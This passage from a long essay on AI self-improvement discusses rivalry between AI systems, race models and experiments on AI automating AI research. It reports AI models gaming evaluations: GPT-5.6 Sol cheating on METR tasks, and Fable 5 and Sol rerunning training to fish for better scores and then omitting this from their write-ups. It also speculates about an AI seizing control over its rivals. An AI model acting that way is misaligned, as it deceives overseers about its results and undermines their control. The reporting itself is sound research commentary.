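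### Societies of AI agents

Hutter considers how competition would change a society that already contains many intelligent programs. The programs may begin with different goals, but those that seek more computing power tend to get it and can use it to spread. Soon, most of the society consists of programs that compete for resources and limit their hostility only when doing so benefits them. Hutter compares this with human societies, which have mostly replaced war with economic competition because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides.

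This kind of selection could remove what Chalmers considers the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, which is that AI systems might not be motivated to build successors. Programs that refused to improve would be outcompeted by those that improved. If the computing power available to each program keeps growing, Hutter expects competition to push the whole society towards AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible intelligence on his scale.

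But a program can be good at getting resources without being intelligent. Hutter points out that bacteria survive and replicate very well. He also considers an intelligence explosion implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. Larger societies may produce more inventions per year, though they are not necessarily more intelligent. So competition gives the programs a reason to keep improving, but they would still need more computing power to improve very far.

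In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) are more optimistic about what a society can achieve. They reject the idea of a single giant mind and argue that each earlier intelligence explosion created a new social unit. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations without anyone having to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some of this intelligence into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand what the accounting system did for the economy.

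Evans and colleagues expect the next explosion to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could create copies of itself, give each one part of the work and combine the results, and the copies could do the same with their own parts. They see conflict between agents as a resource, but they want institutions to organise it. Agents would have defined roles, like those of judge, attorney and jury in a courtroom. Government AI systems would check those of companies and other branches of government, and vice versa.

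The essay makes a better case for groups than for rivalry. It cites evidence that current reasoning models become more accurate on hard problems by simulating debates between different points of view. But all those points of view belong to one model, and an agent's copies may all work for one owner. The historical examples include independent groups but mostly show people cooperating in larger and larger units.

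### One dominant system or many

Whether rivals would still exist after the first explosion depends on how the leader's head start compares with the time ability takes to double. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of several equal rivals. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as each of them, and two rivals together might match it. If ability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable as each rival. If doubling times keep shrinking, a three-month lead becomes an increasingly large advantage.

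The leader would also have to turn its greater ability into control before the others caught up. It might break into its rivals' computers, buy up the supply of chips or persuade governments to shut its rivals down. Each would take time, and the rivals would have advanced AI to defend themselves. Weaker systems could also unite against the strongest, as countries have often done, unless the leader could defeat them one at a time or offer some of them a better deal.

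Hanson listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens when early wins bring resources for later ones, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when whoever grabs a resource first can easily defend it. It narrows when competitors need each other's products, when information leaks, and when common standards make the leaked information easier to use. At the origin of life, one form of life seems to have eliminated all others. Hanson thought farming and industry produced less unequal results mainly because information leaked more.

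Leaks, common standards and trade keep rivals close in strength and also let them build on each other's work. So if many AI systems are similarly strong, they are more likely to be speeding each other up.

### How rivals could speed each other up

Spillovers are the most direct way for AI systems to speed one another up. When a developer publishes a better training method, or a rival works out how the developer did it, the rival doesn't have to discover the method from scratch and can use its computing power for something else.

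Specialisation helps even if one system is better at everything. Suppose system A needs one day to design a chip and two days to write the software for it, while system B needs three days for either task. Working alone for 18 days, A finishes six chips with their software and B finishes three, nine in total. If B writes only software, A can design ten chips and write the remaining four pieces of software in the same 18 days, so together they finish ten. But trade requires trust, and Yudkowsky argued that people would hire each other far more often if not for taxes, supervision, checking and, above all, a lack of trust. An AI system that bought software from a rival would likewise have to check it for hidden flaws.

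Independent developers may also try different approaches. If an approach has a 20% chance of producing a breakthrough within a year, four approaches that succeed or fail independently have a 59% chance of producing at least one. If all four developers try the same approach, the chance stays at 20%. Rivals often choose the same approach because copying the leader is safer than trying something unusual.

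Competition can also keep making problems harder. A system that gets better at breaking into computers forces others to improve their defences, which gives the attacker a harder target. Predators and prey evolve together in a similar way. Such competition raises the systems' general ability only if the skills they gain are useful outside the contest.

A single owner could reproduce most of these benefits by training specialised systems, funding several approaches and making copies of a system compete, much as some game-playing programs learn by playing against themselves. Fear of losing to a rival is harder to reproduce, because someone who owns all the competitors can't lose to any of them.

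### How rivals could slow each other down

Independence wastes effort when developers keep their discoveries secret. If four developers each discover the same training method and hide it, they have done the same work four times. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

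Dividing computing power among rivals also slows progress when some projects can't be split up. If training the next generation of AI takes all the available chips six months, a rival with a quarter of them would need two years. It could train a smaller model instead, but might miss improvements that appear only at the largest scale.

Even when nobody attacks, conflict forces each system to use computing power for defence, avoid relying on rivals for chips or electricity, and keep backups in case someone destroys a data centre. An attack could set back the whole field. Hanson expected AI systems to avoid destroying the institutions that keep the peace among them, such as property rights, because they would need those institutions themselves.

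Rivals may also agree to slow down, or one may defeat the rest. The winner could progress faster for a short time if it gained the others' chips and discoveries, but any further acceleration would come from something other than rivalry.

### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when developers can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The enmity, e, measures how much teams hate to lose. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

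Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both at 1, this is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If every team knows all the capabilities, the figures rise to 67% and 83%, because a team with a close rival knows it must take risks to win. Less enmity (a lower e) makes the race safer. With e at 0.5 and no information about capabilities, the risk falls to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

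More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. Only the weaker teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

This model explains why rivals might take more risks, but it doesn't show that they make faster progress. It only ranks the teams, without dates, and the ranking stays the same if they all cut safety equally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the model as static, since teams choose once and can't respond to what others do later. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that it also assumes a disaster would affect all firms equally. The model's race ends when the first AI is built, whereas a second singularity would begin with several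 advanced AI systems already running.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) directly models the speed of a takeoff that starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but also makes a catastrophe more likely, and each company takes account of only part of the risk it adds. The table compares racing companies with companies under a common rule, which sets the share of computing power spent on this research at the level that is best for them jointly.

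| Situation | Share of computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Every company in this model has its own computing power and keeps its discoveries private, so the differences in speed come entirely from incentives. Speed varies less than effort does. Raising the research share from 25% to 50% shortens the takeoff only from 22.1 to 18 months, partly because computing power keeps growing during a slower company's longer takeoff.

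The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three companies would spend half their computing power on research. The effect of adding companies also depends on the assumption that the industry's total risk at a given research share stays the same regardless of the number of companies. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of risk, the pressure to race is highest with three companies and then declines.

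If companies in this model publish every discovery immediately, they stop racing. Nobody can get ahead by working harder, so they slow down to the pace of the common rule. Gan averages the companies' research instead of adding it up, so three companies that share everything advance no faster than one company making the same effort alone. The model includes the lost incentive to work harder but leaves out the benefit of combining discoveries, which is how spillovers could speed up progress. Progress might be fastest when discoveries spread after a delay, so that the discoverer gains something and everyone else still learns from it.

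### When rivals hold back

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their speed at any time. They risk a shared disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, which grows at a fixed rate. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is not stable, and the leader pauses once it is some distance ahead of safety knowledge, until that knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can persist, so firms in identical situations could race or hold back depending on what they expect of each other. Restraint is harder when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

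*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that rivals will race however large the potential catastrophe. A catastrophe would hurt all of them no matter who caused it, so it does not affect each one's choice between moving first and moving second. Much depends on whether a firm that waits can expect its rival to wait too, since waiting alone may bring little extra safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the common view that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

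To slow the race in Gan's model, an agreement would also have to limit the pace of development. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but not pace, so it would not slow the race. One company slowing down alone would also have little effect. If one of three companies slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%.

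These models are about companies, and AI systems might behave differently. They might keep agreements better if they could inspect each other's code, or worse if they could hide copies of themselves.

### A toy model of rivals and pooled resources

A simple calculation shows how spillovers and duplicated work could balance. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose one developer with computing power C makes discoveries at a rate proportional to C^λ, where λ is the duplication penalty. If N equal rivals split C between them, each makes discoveries at N^(−λ) times the single developer's rate. Each also benefits from the other N − 1 rivals, but only from the share u of their discoveries that is both new to it and usable by it. A rival's progress relative to the single developer's is then:

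N^(−λ) × [1 + u(N−1)]

With four rivals and λ at 0.5, each rival makes discoveries half as fast as the single developer. If u is 0, it gains nothing from the others and advances at half the single developer's speed. If u is 1/3, it gains as much from the other three as from its own work, so it matches the single developer's speed. If u is 1, it advances twice as fast as the single developer. The table shows results for other numbers of rivals, again with λ at 0.5.

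| Usable share of rivals' discoveries (u) | 2 rivals | 4 rivals | 10 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 1/3 | 0.94 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 3.16 |

Splitting a fixed stock of computing power among rivals therefore helps only if enough ideas pass between the rivals. The break-even value of u is (N^λ − 1)/(N − 1). With λ = 0.5, this is 41% for two rivals, 33% for four and 24% for ten. If λ is 1, a single developer loses nothing to duplication, so the break-even value is 100% and splitting never helps.

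In this model, rivals with their own computing power never slow each other down. If four developers each have computing power C, each advances between one and four times as fast as it would alone. If they merged, the new company would have 4C and advance twice as fast as one of them alone, so the separate developers advance faster than the merged company only if u is above 1/3.

The model leaves out conflict, which could make a new rival slow progress even if it brought its own chips. With four rivals splitting C and u at 1/3, progress would fall from 1 to 0.71 if each rival spent half its computing power on defence. If competition instead led each rival to double the share of its computing power spent on research, progress would rise from 1 to 1.41.

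All the gain from splitting comes from λ, which here represents congestion inside one organisation. A single owner could escape it by dividing its AI systems into four separate teams and sharing every result. It would then advance twice as fast, matching the best four rivals could do. Rivalry would speed up progress further only if it did something the owner could not or would not do, such as making the teams work harder or supporting an approach the owner considered hopeless.

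### Faster growth or runaway growth

Rivalry would leave the growth exponent r unchanged if it only multiplied the speed of research, as a larger supply of chips does. To change r, it would have to change λ or the harder-ideas penalty, β. It could raise λ if different approaches reduced duplication as the workforce grew, or lower β if they opened up new fields when the old ones ran out of easy ideas. Rivalry could also change the generation time. Pressure might make developers shorten training runs or skip tests, while a smaller supply of chips might make each run longer.

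The usable share of discoveries might also change over time. In the most extreme version of Yudkowsky's exception, rivals could use none of each other's discoveries at first and all of them once they became superintelligent. With four rivals and λ at 0.5, progress would then speed up fourfold, from 0.5 to 2. This would fit the idea of a second singularity quite well, since exchange between independent systems would speed up growth after superintelligence. But this speedup would happen only once, because the usable share, u, can't exceed 1.

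Rivals can also give each other better research tools, which make all later work more productive. Burtsev extends the chain-reaction formula to a network of developers and shows that the network can be above the threshold for self-amplification even when every developer is below it. Suppose each developer's own loop has a reproduction number of 0.6 and each link from another developer adds 0.2. The combined number is 0.8 for two developers, 1.0 for three and 1.2 for four, so improvements would start to amplify each other once a fourth joined. If they all stopped sharing, the number would fall to 0.6 and the amplification would stop. One owner of four laboratories with the same links would also reach 1.2, so this too is an argument for exchange more than for rivalry.

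### Conditions for rivalry to speed up progress

Independent AI systems would be most likely to advance faster than a single owner with the same total resources under these conditions:

- Several systems of similar strength survive the first explosion. Either the leader's head start is short compared with the time ability takes to double, or the others can unite against it.
- Each system can use enough of the others' discoveries to make up for dividing the computing power.
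- The systems differ enough to make different discoveries, but not so much that they can't use each other's.
- Discoverers keep an advantage long enough to make the research worthwhile, and the discoveries then spread.
- The systems spend little on attack, defence and duplicate supplies of chips and energy.
- No agreement to slow down holds, perhaps because the rivals consider the shared risk small or can't check each other's progress.
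- A single owner could not, or would not, get the same benefits by dividing its own systems into competing teams.
- For growth to run away instead of just becoming faster, rivalry must also raise λ above β or strengthen the links between developers until their combined reproduction number exceeds 1.

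## Experiments in which AI systems try to improve AI

Whether self-improvement could lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how well AI systems can improve AI, and researchers have begun to test this directly. In some experiments, an AI agent rewrites the software it runs on, while in others it works on research problems that human experts have also attempted.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

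An AI agent is a language model plus the software around it, called the scaffold, which gives the model tools, instructions and a record of earlier steps. The scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent that can program can edit its own scaffold.

The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, this program would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help it achieve its goals. For years, nobody found a feasible way to build one. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a coding test. The system starts with a single coding agent, and in each round it selects agents from an archive of earlier versions to edit copies of their own code. It then tests the new versions, and their scores help decide which ones to build on. The archive lets the system develop several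 lines of agents at once instead of always working from the latest version.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists results on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine's success rate rose from 20% to 50%, and SICA, another agent that edits its own code, went from 17% to 53%. Systems that started with higher scores gained less. Live-SWE-agent, which builds new tools for itself while it works, rose from 70.6% to 75.4%. It eliminated only about a sixth of its failures, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine eliminated three-eighths. The comparison is rough because the systems used different models and methods.

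*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) presents a successor called ELITE, which skips the coding test during the search. It looks for weaknesses in its current code, proposes several improvements, combines them in a new version and checks only that this version works. On 60 tasks from a related test, SWE-bench Pro, its success rate rose from 60% to 85.6%. On the same tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley–Gödel Machine reached 88.3%. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine as judging agents by all their descendants.

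These scores amount to about 51, 52 and 53 tasks out of 60. ELITE finished its search almost nine times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine, but all three methods scored similarly despite being quite different. A shared limit, such as the ability of the underlying model, could explain this, though 60 tasks are too few to be sure.

A better scaffold can help a model find the right file or try again after a failure, but the same model still makes every decision. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) tested 30 agents from one model family. Most of them failed on 23 of 55 tasks, and there was at least one task that none of them solved. Choosing the best of several agents' answers reaches the best agent's performance limit sooner but does not raise that limit. On a public coding test, the gain from each extra round of revision shrank towards zero, partly because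 the remaining tasks were harder.

Bobadilla-Suarez argues that agents built on a fixed model must eventually reach a limit, but that they could escape diminishing returns for a while if rewriting the scaffold keeps making new kinds of change possible. The paper proposes an experiment to test this but does not run it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that better models raise the limit.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also can't edit the procedure that selects parents and manages the archive. The systems Gödel Agent and Hyperagents let agents rewrite the procedure that generates their changes. This is closer to what Yampolskiy calls strong self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself, but it doesn't make the underlying model more capable.

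### Longer tasks

AI research involves much longer tasks than most coding tests do. METR tracks progress on longer tasks with a measure called the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

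In a January 2026 update, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 6.5 months over the whole record and every 4.3 months since 2023. At the faster pace, they grow about sevenfold a year.

Cheating can make a model's measured time horizon almost meaningless. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

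Even without cheating, the tasks differ from most real work. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of them automatically, none requires working with other agents, and few punish mistakes. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that between June and October 2026, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete inside the company 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's data predicted. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

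METR has also tried measuring progress with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on an AI agent buys the same improvement as spending on human labour. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR applied this to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 worth of labour on each 1% speedup. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimised entry. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The highest expenditure horizon was about $3,300, so human labour was better value for larger budgets.

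METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people worked faster with a newer model. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model further, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot covered one task and compared two AI models with each other, so it doesn't measure the full benefit of using AI.

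### Choosing which experiments to run

An AI researcher has to choose experiments as well as run them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose experiments, separately from how well they program. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports the results. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each run allows 40 hours of computing on one H100, a type of AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent but designed their experiments without AI help, and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task.

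Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, meaning that it could match in about 17 hours of computing a result that took an expert 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differed so much between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes the result. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

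The leading models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. These trends can differ because the efficiency score of a model that beats the expert depends on how soon it reached the expert's level. If a new model gets there in 10 hours instead of 20, efficiency doubles even if the final result is no better.

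Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models were inventing anything. They had Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Some adjusted the settings of a known method, others combined several known methods, and a few changed a known method's structure. None of these, and none of the human experts' final submissions, contained a structural component that was new to the literature. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, so the tasks seem to reward skilful recombination, at least within 40 hours of computing.

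The models also handled chance variation worse than the experts did. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

The models were also less efficient when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so that the models had to work out what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the scoring method, and might also have done worse without it.

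Jaffe and Sherburn applied their results to the threshold for self-sustaining progress in Cunningham and colleagues' model. Since December 2025, the models' experimental efficiency has risen by about 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If this also held inside a fully automated AI company, progress would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the benefit of better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The calculation assumes that the trend from small tasks on one chip carries over to leading companies, which run many experiments at once on a far larger scale.

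### Inventing a new method

In TasteVal, a model can do well by combining existing methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could discover a new one. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that lets a model teach itself from its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch gave each 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

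On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and credited the method with 15%, and that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A company using such models would need people to check their claims, which would use up some of the time saved.

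Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, fell short of the SDPO paper's results even though they had probably seen the paper in training, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. Astra came closest by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments.

The test used only one invention, SDPO, which is hard to match. Published methods are the human attempts that worked, and many competent researchers would also fail to invent something as good with the same computing time.

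### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more freedom. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional chip time to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

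They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The engineering went well. The agents fixed problems with rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in mainly to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first ideas also resembled the authors' own.

The agents did much worse once those ideas ran into trouble. They abandoned promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In fifteen rounds of self-review, AI reviewers rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a new approach. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

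A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced many of the same failures, although Sol used up its model budget in just over two days. The evidence still comes from only two research questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

### Strong execution, weaker invention

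These results differ partly because they come from different models. Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, is older than Opus 5.5 and scored 0.84 on TasteVal, slightly below the best experts. But if both tests measured the same skill, a model that nearly matches experts at choosing experiments would probably not write such poor papers.

A more important difference is how much of the problem people have already solved for the AI. SWE-bench and TasteVal give the AI a fixed goal and a quick way to check progress, and AI does well on both. Epoch's test also had a clear goal, but existing methods were not enough to reach it. Kirgis and colleagues also had the agents decide what counted as a good answer.

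Two other tests support this explanation. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers' own estimated accuracy was 77%. *InnoGym*, which tests agents on 18 engineering and scientific problems, found that some agents produce novel approaches, but these are too unreliable to improve results much.

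It is less clear how much this weakness would slow self-improvement. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had agents repeatedly edit the training code of a small language model. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes him as saying that the work was not yet groundbreaking research but that the adjustments were "real". Such adjustments can add up, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, which became 33 times as fast through 82 improvements averaging just over 4% each. However, Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

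### Repeated generations

None of these experiments tests repeated self-improvement, in which one model trains a better model, which then trains the next. The coding agents rewrite their scaffolds but keep the same underlying model. In TasteVal and in Epoch's test, the AI researcher trains other models, but those models never take over the research.

Some systems change the model itself. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* lists Absolute Zero, which raised its score on a coding test from 19.9% to 31.7% by training through self-play. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) cites two newer systems, SIA and HELIX, that update both the model and its scaffold. These come closer to the full loop of self-improvement, but a higher coding score doesn't show that a model has become better at designing its successors.

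A direct test would give several generations of AI systems the same amount of computing power and measure how much each one improved the next. Progress would be accelerating if the gains grew or each generation took less time, and slowing toward a stop if the gains shrank. Such a test is hard to run because models small enough to train many times are too weak to do the research, and each new generation of leading models takes months and enormous computing power. The closest substitute is to study companies that already use their models to develop new ones, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic.

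## Experiments with many agents working together or against each other

A company that automated its AI research would run thousands or millions of agents at once, so the speed of its research would depend on how much each extra agent adds. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving the same task to groups of different sizes. They have also set AI systems against each other in a few experiments.

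### Naam's doubts about large numbers

In an October 2026 guest post on Noah Smith's blog, Naam argued that adding agents helps AI solve problems faster but does much less to help it solve harder ones. He compared the results of real agent teams with the assumptions behind forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson's illustrative model assumes that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. This implies a duplication penalty, λ, of about 1.4, above the maximum of 1 in Jones's equation.

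Naam describes a series of increasingly weak returns from adding agents. If output grows as the 0.5 power of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. With a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output. With even weaker returns, each tenfold increase adds less than the last. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams fits logarithmic returns or worse.

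Logarithmic returns would prevent a runaway loop. Suppose a million AI agents are already at work, and research speed rises by one unit each time their number doubles. A million is about 20 doublings from a single agent, so another doubling would speed up research by only 5%, compared with 52% if λ were 0.6. If β is 0.4, harder ideas cut the percentage growth rate by 24% each time software doubles in efficiency. Growth would therefore slow with logarithmic returns and accelerate with a λ of 0.6.

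However, test scores can rise logarithmically even when agents share work perfectly. Suppose a test gets harder so quickly that every 10 extra points take ten times as much work. A hundred agents could then do 100 times as much work as one and still score only 20 points higher. A model with a penalty for ideas getting harder to find already accounts for this difficulty, so inferring a low λ from the same curve would count it twice. A better way to measure λ is to see how much longer a small team needs to match a large one.

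### Small teams, large teams and lone agents

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using 100 agents for 12 hours. The agents worked alone, as one team with a shared forum, or as ten teams of ten with no contact between teams. In each case, a program scored every attempt and kept the best. The 12 tasks included speeding up code for AI chips, writing a formal proof and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. The main experiments used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model.

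Adding more lone agents brought diminishing returns, with the first 50 achieving between 81% and 100% of the gain from all 100. Ten teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the formal proof, the best team scored 55 out of 100, compared with 19 for the best lone agent.

The single team of 100 attempted only four tasks. It lost to the ten small teams on all four, by 8% to 30%, and also scored lower than a team of 64. The evidence for this decline is weak, because Wang and colleagues ran each of the larger team sizes only one to five times per task. For teams of 64 and 100, the forum index listed only the newest and unread posts, which may have made older discoveries harder to find.

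A simple formula explains most of the pattern. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of N independent attempts is expected to score about:

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The average score of one attempt is μ, and σ measures how much attempts vary. The square root grows so slowly that going from 100 attempts to 10 loses little, so forming teams is worthwhile if they raise the average enough. On a task of classifying the points of a network, the average agent scored 52 and the average team of ten scored 79. A single large team gets no benefit from variation because it counts as one attempt.

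Teams did better partly because their members copied each other. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. In a large team, copying can make everyone settle on one approach too early. Appointing a manager did not help. On a task about tracing groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored lower than the average team without a manager, because workers had to wait for instructions and could share findings only through the manager.

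The ten separate teams resemble rivals that keep their discoveries secret, except that one owner runs them all and takes the best result.

### When communication helps

Small teams of agents that communicate can also solve problems that single agents cannot. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave identical agents a shared workspace and told each to start with a different approach and adopt another agent's only after seeing a clearly better result. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games in which players must work out the rules for themselves.

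| Task | Best of the independent agents | Communicating team | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving ARC-AGI-3 games (five agents) | 2.2% | 8.0% | Not given |
| Packing shapes into a rectangle (score out of 1) | 0.893 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| Recognising handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy (smaller is better) | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes | 2,461 bytes |

Matching the team of five agents on ARC-AGI-3 would have taken 33 independent agents. In 65% of its trials, the team solved one game that no single agent had solved in 64 attempts. This is evidence that more agents can solve harder problems as well as work faster. But the team never solved 21 of the 25 games. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on the same test, so replacing the model helped far more than running five copies of the old one.

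That comparison supports Smith's reply to Naam. Smith is unsure how much the limits of agent teams matter while the underlying models keep improving at such a steady, impressive rate. More agents can sometimes make up for a weaker model, though. At the same price, Wang and colleagues' small-model teams outperformed five agents running on the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks.

Communication does not always help agents. In Park and colleagues' experiment, independent agents did better than communicating ones until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents often can't tell which partial solution is best, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones. To benefit from communication, a team needs enough time to build on its discoveries and a reliable way to tell which ones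 are improvements.

Different budgets may explain why some studies find much lower limits on team size. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 configurations and concluded that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each one too little capacity to reason. Its trials averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens, while Park and colleagues' teams of five used about 24 million output tokens.

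The evidence is also mixed on how task difficulty affects the benefit of using teams. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that teams helped most on easy programming tasks, whereas Wang and Park found some of their largest gains on tasks that single agents rarely or never solved. One possible explanation is that teams help most with problems slightly too hard for a single agent, and hardly at all with much harder ones.

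### Agents that get in each other's way

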